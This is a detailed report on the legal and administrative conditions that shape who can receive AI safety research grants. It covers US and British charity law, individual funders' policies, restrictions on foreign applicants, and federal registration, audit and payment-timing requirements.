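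A social welfare organisation, called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, is a non-profit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. It doesn't need advance approval from the IRS to pay an individual whose work furthers its social purpose.

The donor gives up the charitable deduction in both cases. Money already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund cannot go back to the donor, so someone who put it there for tax reasons cannot move it into an LLC to pay the engineer. Donors often make that choice long before they hear of a particular researcher, and sometimes before they take any interest in AI safety.

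The table shows what a $60,000 grant for safety research would require for three kinds of US recipient.

| Vehicle | Person with no organisation | Company without charitable status | University or public charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Selection procedure with IRS approval, yearly reports | Expenditure responsibility | Ordinary grant agreement |
| Public charity | Charitable purpose, records of the recipient and the grant | Charitable purpose, control over how the company uses the money | Ordinary grant agreement |
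| Donor-advised fund | Not possible without penalty tax | Expenditure responsibility | Ordinary payment by the sponsoring organisation |
| Donor's own LLC | Agreement between the parties | Agreement between the parties | Agreement between the parties |
| Social welfare organisation | Work that furthers its social purpose | Work that furthers its social purpose | Work that furthers its social purpose |

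The engineer will probably owe income tax on the money, whichever funding vehicle it comes from. The tax exemption for scholarships covers only students working towards a degree, so an independent researcher who needs $60,000 to live on would need to ask for more to cover the tax.

### British charities

The law in England and Wales has no separate category of private foundation, and charities do not need a regulator's approval to make grants. In June 2026 the regulator, the Charity Commission, replaced its advice on grant-making with *Making grants to charities and other organisations*. A charity can usually fund a company or other organisation that is not a charity if its governing document allows this and the work furthers the charity's purposes.

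When a charity funds an organisation that is not a charity, it must restrict the grant to work that serves its own purposes. The grant can cover rent, staff or training if these costs further those purposes. A British AI safety company could therefore ask a charity to fund a specific study, but not to give it money to spend as it likes. A charity can give an unrestricted grant to another charity whose purposes are the same as its own or narrower.

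Trustees also have to check the organisation, agree the terms in writing and monitor the spending. They must make sure any personal benefit is incidental, a necessary by-product of the charitable work. A researcher's salary could count as incidental if it were reasonable for the work, but a payment that mainly enriched the company's owners would not.

These steps resemble expenditure responsibility in the US, but the consequences of a mistake are less automatic. An American foundation that omits a required step owes tax at a fixed rate. In Britain, the Commission may get involved if trustees cannot show that they have met their duties, and it considers each case individually. This gives British trustees more room for judgement, although a cautious board may respond to vague duties by funding only registered charities.

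About a third of the grant money that charities awarded in 2024 went to recipients other than charities. The Charity Commission's announcement *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant-making* puts the total at £17.84 billion, of which £12 billion went to other charities, but does not break down the rest.

The new guidance covers grants to organisations, so it would not apply if the engineer lived in Britain and applied alone. British charities have long paid scholarships and research grants to individuals, and can do so when the payment furthers their purposes and benefits the public.

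### What the funders' own policies allow

A large funder can avoid some of these legal limits by making grants through several entities, since one may be able to pay an applicant that another cannot. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation and the Good Ventures Foundation among the entities that award the grants it recommends.

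This helps explain why Coefficient Giving can consider such a wide range of applicants. It funds university research, individuals and new groups, and has told founders that it would also consider public benefit corporations whose work has a charitable purpose. It does not expect to fund other for-profit companies. It warns that paying a company adds time and complexity, and offers to introduce promising companies to investors instead.

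The engineer might still find nowhere to apply. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* page had no open call for small technical research projects. The call for founders starts at $200,000. Another scheme funds career changes, including self-study, and would suit the engineer if they presented the year as preparation for a safety career. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* accepts individuals but is not mainly for direct research. The engineer could send the proposal anyway, but Coefficient Giving says it rarely funds unsolicited proposals.

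The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells successful charities to expect their money within about 20 business days, but warns that reviews by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. At least some of its charitable grants therefore come from donor-advised funds, which cannot legally pay individuals. This may explain why SFF requires individuals to already have a fiscal sponsor.

Companies get their SFF grants from the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a public benefit corporation whose main client is Jaan Tallinn. It is not a donor-advised fund, so the ban on such funds paying individuals does not apply to it directly. SFF might be able to use it to pay independent researchers. But SFF also refers to US charity law when explaining its limits on funding companies abroad, so some of the corporation's money may come with charitable conditions.

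A university can submit several applications to the same SFF round if each comes from a separate laboratory or project, so it does not need the internal competition it may have to hold for NSF's X-Labs.

The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, had some of the most open terms. According to its *Secure AI Grant*, it accepted applications from individuals, informal teams, non-profits and companies, though it expected companies to explain why they needed a grant. It awarded about $5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to $300,000, so the engineer's request would have been a normal size.

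In late 2025, Foresight capped overheads at 10% of direct research costs. On a $60,000 award, that allows about $5,450, compared with $6,000 under Schmidt Sciences' cap of 10% of the total. An engineer working at home might not need either amount, but a host institution could find both too low. Foresight was already changing the programme's focus and planned to fund only a few exceptional projects in that round, so its terms may no longer apply.

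The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund with money from AI companies and philanthropists. When the Forum announced the fund in October 2023, it said the fund would support independent researchers affiliated with universities, research institutions and start-ups. "Independent" here meant independent of the companies paying for the research. The engineer has no affiliation, so they would not fit this description, even though many people would call them an independent researcher. The fund issues separate calls on particular topics, and the terms of each call can differ.

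Schmidt Sciences' two 2026 calls differed on whether independent researchers could apply, so the engineer would need to check whichever call is open.

### Eligibility on a shared platform

In 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors consider the same applications and split the cost of grants more than one of them wants to make. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) states that applicants do not need charitable status and that individuals, companies and social welfare organisations can all apply. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors, and hoped to run another about every three months.

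The platform has its own non-profit, which can receive charitable donations and pass them on as grants, and its own LLC, which signs contracts with recipients that are not charities. Donors can also pay grantees directly. The standard fees are 2% for the people who evaluate applications and 3% for the platform, so donors would pay $3,000 on top of the engineer's $60,000.

An applicant who is eligible for the platform may not be eligible for all the money on it, because each donor can exclude types of recipient for legal, tax or ethical reasons. If a donor had only a donor-advised fund, for example, their money could go to a university laboratory but not directly to the engineer. The engineer is therefore competing for some unknown part of the $15–25 million. Habryka did not say how much of the first round's money could go to individuals, and that figure would be more useful to the engineer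 than the total.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was a well-known source of small grants for individuals, who could apply at any time of year without an introduction. In August 2026, its managers announced that they were stepping down and closing it. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that it no longer takes applications. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

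The main reason was that Parikh and his colleagues thought they could do more good in other work, some of it also in grantmaking. But he also described legal difficulties. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and many of the grants that most excited him were complicated for CEA to make, including grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy advocacy. These took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk, and he limited which grants he would consider in order to suit CEA's operations.

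This is one manager's account. He presents his preference for fewer constraints as a matter of taste, and he says that most of the fund's grants caused CEA no such difficulty. Still, his account suggests that funders can find some grants impractical even when the law allows them. Public charities can pay individuals without the IRS's advance approval, yet a fund that had done so for years still found some of these grants slow and risky to make, which an outsider could not have learned from its eligibility rules.

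The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team and a seed grant of about $1 million. The engineer could apply at any time, and $60,000 is well within the typical range listed on EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Parikh wrote that the new fund still covers the types of grant that had caused legal difficulty, and that EA Funds and CEA are working on better processes for them.

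The new fund starts with $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the old fund's average size. The old fund made roughly 85 grants a year over its lifetime. EA Funds is trying to raise more money, so this comparison may soon be out of date. Until it succeeds, an individual who meets every condition could be turned down because the fund has run short.

Parikh's team kept control of most of the old fund's remaining money. About a quarter was to go to the new fund, and the managers planned to distribute the rest mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They transferred almost all the applications they had permission to transfer. Applicants who had not given permission would presumably have had to start again.

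An engineer who was eligible for a small grant in July 2026 was still eligible for one in September. No law changed in August, but the engineer's eligibility depended on EA Funds deciding to open a replacement that accepts individuals, and on Habryka having built a platform that also does. If EA Funds had chosen to support only organisations, which would have been simpler to administer, independent researchers would have lost one of their few standing sources of money.

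The new fund also has to earn donors' trust from the beginning. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund, but it wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on that evaluation for the new fund because the team and scope are different. It also removed Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund from its platform because Longview is closing that fund too. Donors who follow Giving What We Can's advice may therefore wait to give until it has evaluated the new fund, which would leave less money for applicants in the fund's first year.

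## Rules on the applicant's country

Applicants abroad must meet the rules on legal form and usually some rules on location too. Funders use "foreign" for four situations: the organisation is legally registered abroad, the work takes place abroad, the researcher lives abroad, or the researcher lives in the funder's country but holds another citizenship.

### Four tests of location

For ordinary NSF projects, the country of a researcher's employer matters more than the researcher's citizenship. An Indian citizen who studies deception in language models at a university in Texas can lead such a project. An American citizen who does the same research for a non-profit in Bangalore would find it much harder to get NSF funding, because NSF would rarely pay the non-profit.

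NSF's *Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems (Safe-OSE)* (2024) used all four tests in a single call. The programme was not for AI safety; it offered up to $1.5 million per project to make widely used open-source products more secure. The applicant had to be a US organisation. At a company or non-profit, the lead researcher had to be an employee who normally lived in the US, though they could run the project during a temporary stay abroad. Foreign academics could join a team but could not receive NSF money, and foreign organisations could not receive subawards.

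Under the citizenship test, US citizens or permanent residents had to own and control more than half of an applicant company. Its staff needed only the legal right to work in the US. The Indian researcher could therefore have led a project at someone else's company while on a work visa, but a company she founded would have been ineligible if she had kept 60% of the shares.

X-Labs applies a citizenship test to senior staff, which excludes a Chinese citizen who could lead an ordinary NSF grant at an American university.

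### How NSF treats foreign partners

NSF's *Pre-Submission Information* describes two ways for an American applicant to work with a foreign group. In the simpler one, the two groups propose a cooperative project, and the American applicant requests money only for the US part. The foreign group then needs a grant from somewhere else, often its own government, and the project can stall if either application fails.

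In the other, the American applicant pays the foreign partner from the NSF budget, through a subaward or a consultancy fee. It can do this only if it considers the partner essential to the project. It must also justify the benefit to US research and education by explaining:

1. why the partner cannot get the support it needs from resources in its own country;
2. why the partner can do the work more effectively than an American organisation or individual;
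3. what unique expertise, facilities, data or access to a place the partner has that American researchers generally lack;
4. what significant opportunities for research, training or education the partner offers the US.

The applicant has to address all four points in the project description and tick a box on the cover sheet. The same conditions apply whether the partner is an institution or an individual.

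Suppose an American university wants to pay a Brazilian group $40,000 to test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests in Portuguese and in Brazil's indigenous languages. The group has native speakers and local contacts, so the second and third points are easy to argue. It would be harder to justify paying a researcher in São Paulo who proves theorems about AI agents. She may be the best person for the job, but the university would have to argue that no American could do it as effectively. NSF's conditions suit research that depends on a place, such as work at a telescope in Chile. Much AI safety research needs only a computer and access to models, so a strong foreign researcher may have trouble meeting NSF's conditions.

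The NSF places extra conditions on some applicants registered in the US. A US university that wants to spend grant money at its overseas campus must explain why it cannot do the work in the US. The US subsidiary of a foreign organisation must contact an NSF programme officer before preparing a proposal.

### Foreign talent programmes

Some governments pay researchers abroad to bring their skills or results home. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, is the best-known example. US officials worried that some of the contracts required researchers to hide the arrangement or hand over the results of work that American taxpayers had funded.

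Congress included a rule about "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A programme generally counts as one if its sponsor is in a country of concern or on certain US government lists, and if it rewards the researcher for harmful conduct. The reward can be money, a title or a laboratory, and the conduct includes passing on intellectual property without permission and concealing the contract from an employer. The countries of concern are China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and the Secretary of State can add others.

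Anyone currently in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme cannot be a senior member of a project that NSF has funded since 20 May 2024, according to NSF's research security notice (2025). This rule concerns a person's contracts and is separate from the four location tests. An American professor with a paid second post in Shenzhen may be ineligible, but the rule does not exclude a Chinese citizen with no such contract or a researcher who has left a programme.

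Each senior researcher must certify that they are not in a malign programme, and project leaders must certify again every year. The institution must keep copies of contracts for foreign posts in case NSF asks for them. A university with a compliance office can manage this, but a small non-profit may find it easier not to hire someone with a complicated history abroad, even if that person is eligible.

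Universities with NSF grants also have to report any source associated with a country of concern that gives them $50,000 or more in a year. For an individual donor, NSF looks first at citizenship, so a gift from a Chinese citizen who has lived in London for thirty years counts as coming from China. The university can still accept the gift, but a cautious one may decline it.

### Tighter US rules in 2025 and 2026

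In May 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, announced that it would stop grant recipients from passing money to foreign partners as subawards (Fierce Biotech, *NIH tightens reins on subawards, ending the process for foreign recipients*). NIH allowed its staff to renegotiate existing awards so that an American group could take over the foreign partner's work. If a project could not continue without the partner, NIH would negotiate an end to the project. NIH funds little AI safety research, but its decision shows how quickly an agency can withdraw an option that applicants have relied on for years.

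NSF still allows foreign subawards, but it plans to ban some partnerships. In a letter to researchers dated 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF announced that NSF-funded projects could not involve organisations on US restricted-party lists or those organisations' employees. NSF had previously considered such cases one at a time, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). It has now concluded that no safeguards would be sufficient.

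The ban would cover more than payments. A senior researcher on an NSF project could not work with a listed organisation on that project, even if each side paid its own costs. While the award lasted, they also could not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research funding from one. The letter includes "other transactions" among the affected types of funding, so the ban would also apply to X-Labs.

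The University of California, San Francisco tells its researchers that the lists come from several departments, including War, Commerce, Treasury and State, and that the government created them under different laws and for different purposes. An organisation can therefore be on a list for reasons unrelated to the proposed research. In 2025, for example, the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its list of organisations subject to export restrictions. The academy is a non-profit laboratory that hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety in 2024. Under the planned ban, an American professor could not use an NSF grant to write a paper on safety testing with one of the academy's staff.

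A fixed list is easier for universities to apply than a judgement about each project, and NSF argues that following the Department of War's approach will reduce paperwork. But the list applies equally to a joint paper on how to test models and to work with military uses. It would stop some of the safety research that most needs Chinese participation, such as agreeing on common tests.

NSF intends to start the ban in fiscal year 2027, together with the new guide that will replace its current rules. Until then, the older conditions on foreign partners apply.

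A separate proposal would affect every federal agency. In May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a draft rewrite of the Uniform Guidance. One clause would prohibit using federal funds to collaborate with "covered" foreign countries or organisations, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). A legal alert, *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Federal Assistance Regulations*, describes the clause as extending to all federal assistance the limits that the Wolf Amendment has placed on NASA's cooperation with China since 2011.

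The clause would reach well beyond China. It covers foreign adversaries and "countries of particular concern", a label that the State Department gives to governments for severe violations of religious freedom. In recent years the label has applied to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. A federal advisory commission has repeatedly urged the department to add India, but the department has not done so. If it did, American universities could lose the right to use federal money for work with Indian partners, for reasons unrelated to research security.

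Congress has blocked OMB from issuing its proposed grants rule until 11 December 2026. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) says that the existing Uniform Guidance remains in force until then, and that the next funding law could extend the block or drop it. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a federation of biologists, warns that other agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies.

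The revised draft of NSF's guide no longer follows OMB's proposal, but it keeps weaker limits on international partnerships. Research organisations still object that these limits could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the US (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). An American team planning a project with a foreign partner in 2027 cannot yet know which rules will apply.

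### Britain, the EU and Canada

Under AISI's Challenge Fund, a foreign university could lead a project and sign the agreement without a British partner. NSF bases its conditions on the benefit to American research and education, while AISI mainly wanted results it could use in its own testing and policy work, such as a good method for detecting sabotage by AI agents, and it could use those wherever they were developed.

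The European Union's rules fall between the two. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021–2027, has a budget of more than €90 billion. A standard collaborative project needs at least three independent organisations, each from a different member or associated country, with at least one from a member state. Associated countries have signed an agreement to take part and usually pay into the budget. Britain has been one since 2024. Canada joined in the same year, but only for the part of the programme that funds collaborative research on global challenges and industrial technology.

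Organisations from any country can join most projects, but the EU automatically funds only those in member states, associated countries and a long list of low- and middle-income countries. Brazil, China and India are not on that list, so their universities normally cover their own costs. The EU can make an exception if the call for proposals provides for it or if the university's participation is essential. Brazilian and Indian research agencies have sometimes paid their own universities' share.

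The EU can also close a call to outsiders to protect its security or strategic interests, as it has done for some quantum and space research. Chinese organisations cannot take part in "innovation actions", which build and test products close to the market. A Chinese group might therefore be able to join a theoretical project on AI reliability but not a pilot of the resulting software.

Individual researchers have an easier route. The European Research Council, which is part of Horizon Europe, gives large grants to scientists of any nationality. The host institution must be in an EU member state or associated country, and the researcher usually has to spend at least half their working time in one. A Brazilian scientist could apply from São Paulo with a commitment from a university in Lisbon, and move after winning the grant. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships are meant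 to make researchers move, so applicants cannot have spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months in the host country.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute runs its research programme through CIFAR, a government-supported Canadian research charity. It offered up to $1 million to the Alignment Project "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The Alignment Project accepts applicants from many countries, so the earmark limits which successful teams can receive the Canadian money, but not who may apply.

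CIFAR also makes its own grants under the programme, which Davidson describes as Canadian research drawing on the country's existing AI groups. A foreign researcher's best chance is probably to work with a team at a Canadian institution.

### How US donors fund groups abroad

No general rule prevents an American foundation from funding a foreign organisation. But most foreign charities have never applied for IRS recognition, so the foundation cannot simply treat them as public charities. It can either exercise expenditure responsibility or make an equivalency determination, which establishes that the organisation would count as a public charity if it were American.

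For an equivalency determination, the foundation normally relies on written advice from a qualified lawyer or accountant, who examines the organisation's governing documents, activities and finances. The organisation must permanently commit its assets to charitable purposes, even if it closes, and cannot distribute profits to insiders. It must also stay out of election campaigns and do little lobbying.

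Many organisations must also show broad financial support, often by getting about a third of their income from the public or from governments over five years. Universities are exempt from this test, but a young AI safety group in Nairobi or Prague that gets nearly all its money from one large donor could fail it even if its work is purely charitable. The foundation would then have to use expenditure responsibility.

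A determination costs more at the start but makes later grants simpler. Once the foundation has one, it can give general support with much the same paperwork as for an American charity. Under expenditure responsibility, it has to track how each grant is spent. The advice must use facts from the organisation's current or previous financial year, so the foundation has to renew it regularly. NGOsource, the only service whose assessments Schmidt Sciences accepts, keeps its determinations on file for other funders to use, so a foreign group may find its second American grant easier to get than its first.

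Grants to some foreign universities need neither procedure. US tax rules treat foreign governments and their agencies like public charities for this purpose, if the grant is for charitable work. A Brazilian federal university or an Indian Institute of Technology may well count as a government agency, although a cautious foundation would want a lawyer to confirm it.

Public charities do not have to follow either procedure, though many choose to use one of the two anyway.

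Funders' own policies can be stricter than tax law. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can recommend grants to non-profits in most countries, but not in those that the US has declared foreign adversaries. SFF's FAQ does not name these countries, but the list that the Commerce Department uses in rules on technology imports includes China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. SFF's exclusion is based on the organisation's country, so a Chinese citizen who runs a non-profit in London would not be excluded on this ground, but an American who runs one in Hong Kong probably would be.

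SFF has a much shorter list of countries for companies, which normally have to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. A company elsewhere may still get a recommendation if it makes stricter commitments to open-source development or accepts other legal restrictions. An open-source commitment would suit a company in Bangalore that makes free software for monitoring AI agents, but would be harder for one that tests whether models can help to build weapons, since publishing all its work could be dangerous.

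Coefficient Giving's FAQ for founders does not list excluded countries, but it warns foreign applicants of delays and extra requirements that depend on where they are. Chinese or Russian applicants therefore have more hope than under SFF's rule, though they can be less sure whether they will qualify. A founder could spend months on a proposal before learning the requirements. The money may also reach an Indian or Brazilian founder later than it would reach someone in California, so it would be risky to leave a job expecting it to arrive as soon.

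### Researchers in China, India and Brazil

The table shows what these rules mean for a university or non-profit that wants money for AI safety research.

| Funder | In China | In India or Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Payment only as an essential partner on a US project; planned ban for listed organisations | Payment only as an essential partner on a US project |
| AISI's Challenge Fund (closed) | Open to foreign institutions that passed AISI's eligibility checks | Open to foreign institutions that passed AISI's eligibility checks |
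| Horizon Europe | Can join some projects, usually at its own expense; excluded from innovation actions | Can join most projects, usually at its own expense |
| SFF | Non-profits almost certainly excluded | Non-profits eligible; companies only with extra commitments |
| Coefficient Giving | No exclusion in its FAQ, but extra requirements likely | Possible, with some risk of delay |

The recipient's own government can impose further conditions. Under a Chinese law that took effect in 2017, a foreign non-profit must register an office in mainland China or file its plans with the authorities through a Chinese partner before it can fund work there. For most Chinese laboratories, domestic public funding is much more realistic than foreign grants.

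In India, a non-profit must register with the Home Ministry, or get its permission, before it can accept foreign donations. To register, it must normally have existed for at least three years and have a record of spending on charitable work. A new AI safety group usually cannot meet these conditions, so it has to seek permission for a particular grant. Since 2020, Indian non-profits have also been barred from passing foreign donations on to other organisations, so a large Indian charity cannot receive an American grant and divide it among small research groups.

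The Indian law covers donations but not ordinary commercial payments for services. A foreign funder could therefore hire an Indian company to run a specified set of model evaluations. But this would be a real contract in which the funder decided what work to buy, so it would be a poor way to support a researcher who wanted to follow their own ideas.

Brazil has no comparable system of permits for foreign donations, so a Brazilian group's main obstacles are the funders' own rules. Public universities there often receive outside money through a support foundation, a separate non-profit that manages research projects for the university. An American funder may have to check the foundation as well as the university, because the foundation would be the legal recipient.

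Researchers from all three countries gain many more options if they take a job abroad. A Chinese citizen with an employment contract at a British university could lead an AISI project, and SFF could recommend a grant to that university. The main obstacle would then be getting the job and the visa, which research funders do not control.

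## Audit, registration and payment conditions

An organisation of an eligible type in an eligible country may still be unable to take public money. It may lack the registration needed to submit a proposal, or it may run out of cash before the government reimburses it.

In the US, most of these conditions come from the Uniform Guidance. One test case is an American non-profit that three researchers founded six months ago to study sabotage by AI agents. It seems to fit NSF's definition of an eligible research non-profit.

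### Registration and risk review

The non-profit first has to register in SAM.gov, the US government's database of organisations that receive federal money. It gets an identification number (a Unique Entity Identifier) and certifies that it meets a standard set of federal requirements. The registration becomes active only after separate checks of the organisation's identity and tax details.

NSF does not accept proposals from organisations without an active SAM.gov registration. It cannot correct SAM.gov's records, so a wrong address there could make the non-profit miss a deadline. The non-profit must renew its registration every year. If the registration lapses, NSF cannot approve a new award or make payments on an existing one, and reactivating it takes longer than renewing on time.

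An organisation that will only receive a subaward needs the identification number and an account on NSF's own system, but not the full registration. The non-profit could therefore join a university's proposal sooner than it could submit its own.

NSF tells applicants to allow up to six months for review, and it normally makes an award within 30 days of a programme's recommendation. It may take longer for organisations that have had no NSF award in the past five years, including all new ones. If NSF took the full six months and 30 days, a new non-profit would need other income for at least seven months.

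Before making an award, a federal agency also assesses the risk that the applicant will mismanage the money. The factors it should consider include financial stability, management systems and performance on earlier federal awards, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. A six-month-old organisation has little financial history and probably no earlier awards.

An agency can attach conditions to an award instead of rejecting an applicant that looks risky. The conditions might include more detailed financial reports or payment by reimbursement rather than in advance. This gives new organisations a chance at funding, but reimbursement is hardest on those without reserves, which are also the most likely to look risky.

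### Cost and time records

The eCFR's *Cost Principles*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, allow a non-profit or other recipient to charge a cost to a federal grant only if the cost is necessary for the project, reasonable and adequately documented.

If a non-profit uses one $8,000-a-month cloud account for both an NSF project and a donor's project, it has to divide the bill according to how much each project benefits. If it cannot work out those shares without undue effort, it can use another reasonable basis, but it has to document that basis.

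If an agency later decides that a cost was not allowable, the recipient must repay the money with interest. A university could absorb a $30,000 repayment, but the same amount might equal a month's salaries at a small non-profit.

Salary records have to cover all of an employee's paid work, including the part that donors fund. If a researcher spends three days a week on the NSF project and two on the donor-funded one, the organisation needs records that support charging 60% of their salary to NSF. The budgeted figure alone is not enough. The rules do not require timesheets, but the organisation needs a system that gives reasonable assurance that the charges are accurate.

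A recipient that has not negotiated an indirect cost rate with the government can charge up to 15% of most direct costs without documents to justify the rate, which makes indirect costs simpler for a small organisation. On $200,000 of qualifying direct costs, a non-profit could charge $30,000. If its real overheads were $50,000, it would have to find the other $20,000 elsewhere or negotiate a higher rate, which takes detailed accounts.

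The default limit on indirect costs was 10% for awards issued before October 2024, according to MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards*. NIH returned to 10% on 20 April 2026 because, it says, Congress's 2026 funding law keeps older provisions on indirect costs in force for its awards. A group funded by NIH and another agency may therefore have to use two rates.

### Reports and audits

An official of the organisation must sign each financial report, certifying that it is accurate and acknowledging that false statements can bring criminal or civil penalties. The organisation must also ask for approval before making certain changes, which according to the eCFR include a change in the project's aims, a new subaward, and a cut of 25% or more in the principal investigator's time on the project.

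The agency should normally answer within 30 days, which is a long wait for a group that wants to redirect its project because a newly released model behaves unexpectedly. However, research grants are automatically exempt from many smaller approvals. Unless the grant's terms forbid it, the non-profit could extend its project once by up to a year by giving notice, at no extra cost to the government.

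An organisation needs a federal audit for any year in which it spends $1,000,000 or more of federal money, according to the eCFR's *Audit requirements*. The threshold was $750,000 before the 2024 revision of the Uniform Guidance. The current threshold applies to annual spending across all federal awards. A $2.4 million grant spent evenly over three years comes to $800,000 a year, which alone does not trigger an audit, but a second federal grant of $250,000 a year would take the organisation over the threshold.

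Officials can still inspect the records of an organisation below the audit threshold. If the organisation commissions an audit anyway, perhaps to reassure other funders, it cannot charge the cost to its federal grants.

This audit rule does not apply to companies. A university that makes a subaward to a company must decide what checks are necessary. A group that sells the university a service, such as running a standard set of model tests, is usually a contractor rather than a subaward recipient. Most grant conditions do not apply to a contractor, but it does the work the university ordered instead of its own research.

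Record-keeping, rather than the audit, is probably the main obstacle for small groups. An individual with $60,000 of federal money would be far below the audit threshold, so audits are a weak reason for NSF's ban on unaffiliated individuals. The documentation rules are a stronger reason because they normally apply to grants of any size.

### Changes since August 2025

In August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332 on federal grantmaking. It required senior political appointees to review new grants and told agencies to ask recipients for a written justification each time they draw money. McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance* explains that the order also told OMB to revise the Uniform Guidance to allow "termination for convenience", which lets the government end a grant even if the recipient has done nothing wrong.

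Parts of the order could help new organisations. It asked agencies to fund a broad range of recipients instead of the same ones repeatedly, and to prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates, other things being equal. A small non-profit using the default 15% rate would compare well with a university whose rate is above 50%.

OMB's draft rule of May 2026 would write much of the order into the Uniform Guidance. An agency can already end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, if the law permits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), the draft would let an agency end or suspend a grant whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest. A university that lost a grant could often move the researchers to other projects, but the non-profit might have to dismiss all three.

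One of the draft's three stated objectives is to reduce the burden on recipients, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It is hard to tell whether the draft would achieve this. AIBS, which opposes the draft, notes that OMB conceded it could not quantify the costs. Farm to Table New Mexico's *Less Certainty for Federal Funding* (2026) reports that commenters on the draft worried about extra compliance work and abrupt terminations.

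The draft attracted almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). ConservativeHQ's *Conservative Leaders Applaud OMB's Common Sense Proposed Reforms to Federal Grant Making* reports that members of the Conservative Action Project welcomed the draft as a critical reform.

The draft would not change how universities negotiate their indirect cost rates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. In 2025, NSF and other agencies tried to cap those rates at 15%, but courts blocked the caps, and in 2026 Congress called for more analysis before any change.

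In early December, the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend Congress's block on the draft rule beyond 11 December. For an organisation that applies now, the termination terms could therefore change before it receives its grant.

### AISI's checks and eligible costs

A British non-profit of the same age would face fewer conditions at AISI. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to give their legal registration number or, if they were foreign, the equivalent from their own country. AISI then checked them in Spotlight, a government tool that compares applicants with public records such as the company and charity registers. It also assessed their financial viability.

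AISI rejected an application at this point if the checks indicated financial instability or a risk of fraud. Its guidance for applicants did not set a minimum level of reserves or number of years of accounts. This let AISI use its judgement, but a new organisation could not tell in advance whether it would pass. British companies have up to 21 months after incorporation to file their first accounts, so a six-month-old company would often have nothing on the public register to show that it was solvent.

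AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* committed AISI to covering all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, employers' pension contributions and contractors. Organisations needed a full audit trail for staff time and receipts for travel costs. For overheads, they could claim 20% of their labour costs without further documents, or calculate their own figure and have AISI review it.

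AISI would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. It also excluded contingency funds and the cost of setting up an organisation, including legal fees, a bank account and a website. US federal grants can cover incorporation costs, but only if the agency approves them in advance. A founder who creates a non-profit to become eligible for public money will therefore usually have to pay for the setup from savings or a donor's grant.

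Successful applicants had two weeks to sign an agreement that was typically not negotiable. AISI then expected reports on agreed milestones, usually a monthly call with the AISI researcher assigned to the project, and a final report. It said it would adjust these requirements to the project's size and length. If the recipient could not finish the work, AISI might stop the funding or ask for part of the money back.

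### What payment in arrears costs

AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, so recipients spend the money first and AISI reimburses them later. Each payment also depends on the recipient's milestone reports.

A £240,000 grant spent evenly over 12 months covers £20,000 of costs a month. If a team claims its January costs at the end of January and AISI pays the claim one month later, the team will have spent £40,000, covering January and February, before it receives any money.

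| End of month | Total spent | Received so far | Shortfall just before that month's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| 2 | £40,000 | £0 | £40,000 |
| 3 | £60,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 12 | £240,000 | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| 13 | £240,000 | £220,000 | £20,000 |

Each payment cuts the shortfall to £20,000, but it rises back to £40,000 by the end of the next month. The team needs money to cover the shortfall for almost the whole project and gets the last of it back a month after the work ends. If AISI questions a milestone report and pays a month later than usual, the shortfall reaches £60,000. Buying £30,000 of hardware in the first month, on top of the usual costs, would instead take it to £70,000.

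A university can easily cover a shortfall of this size by paying the researchers from its general funds. Its finance office submits the claims, and the principal investigator may never know that the money was late.

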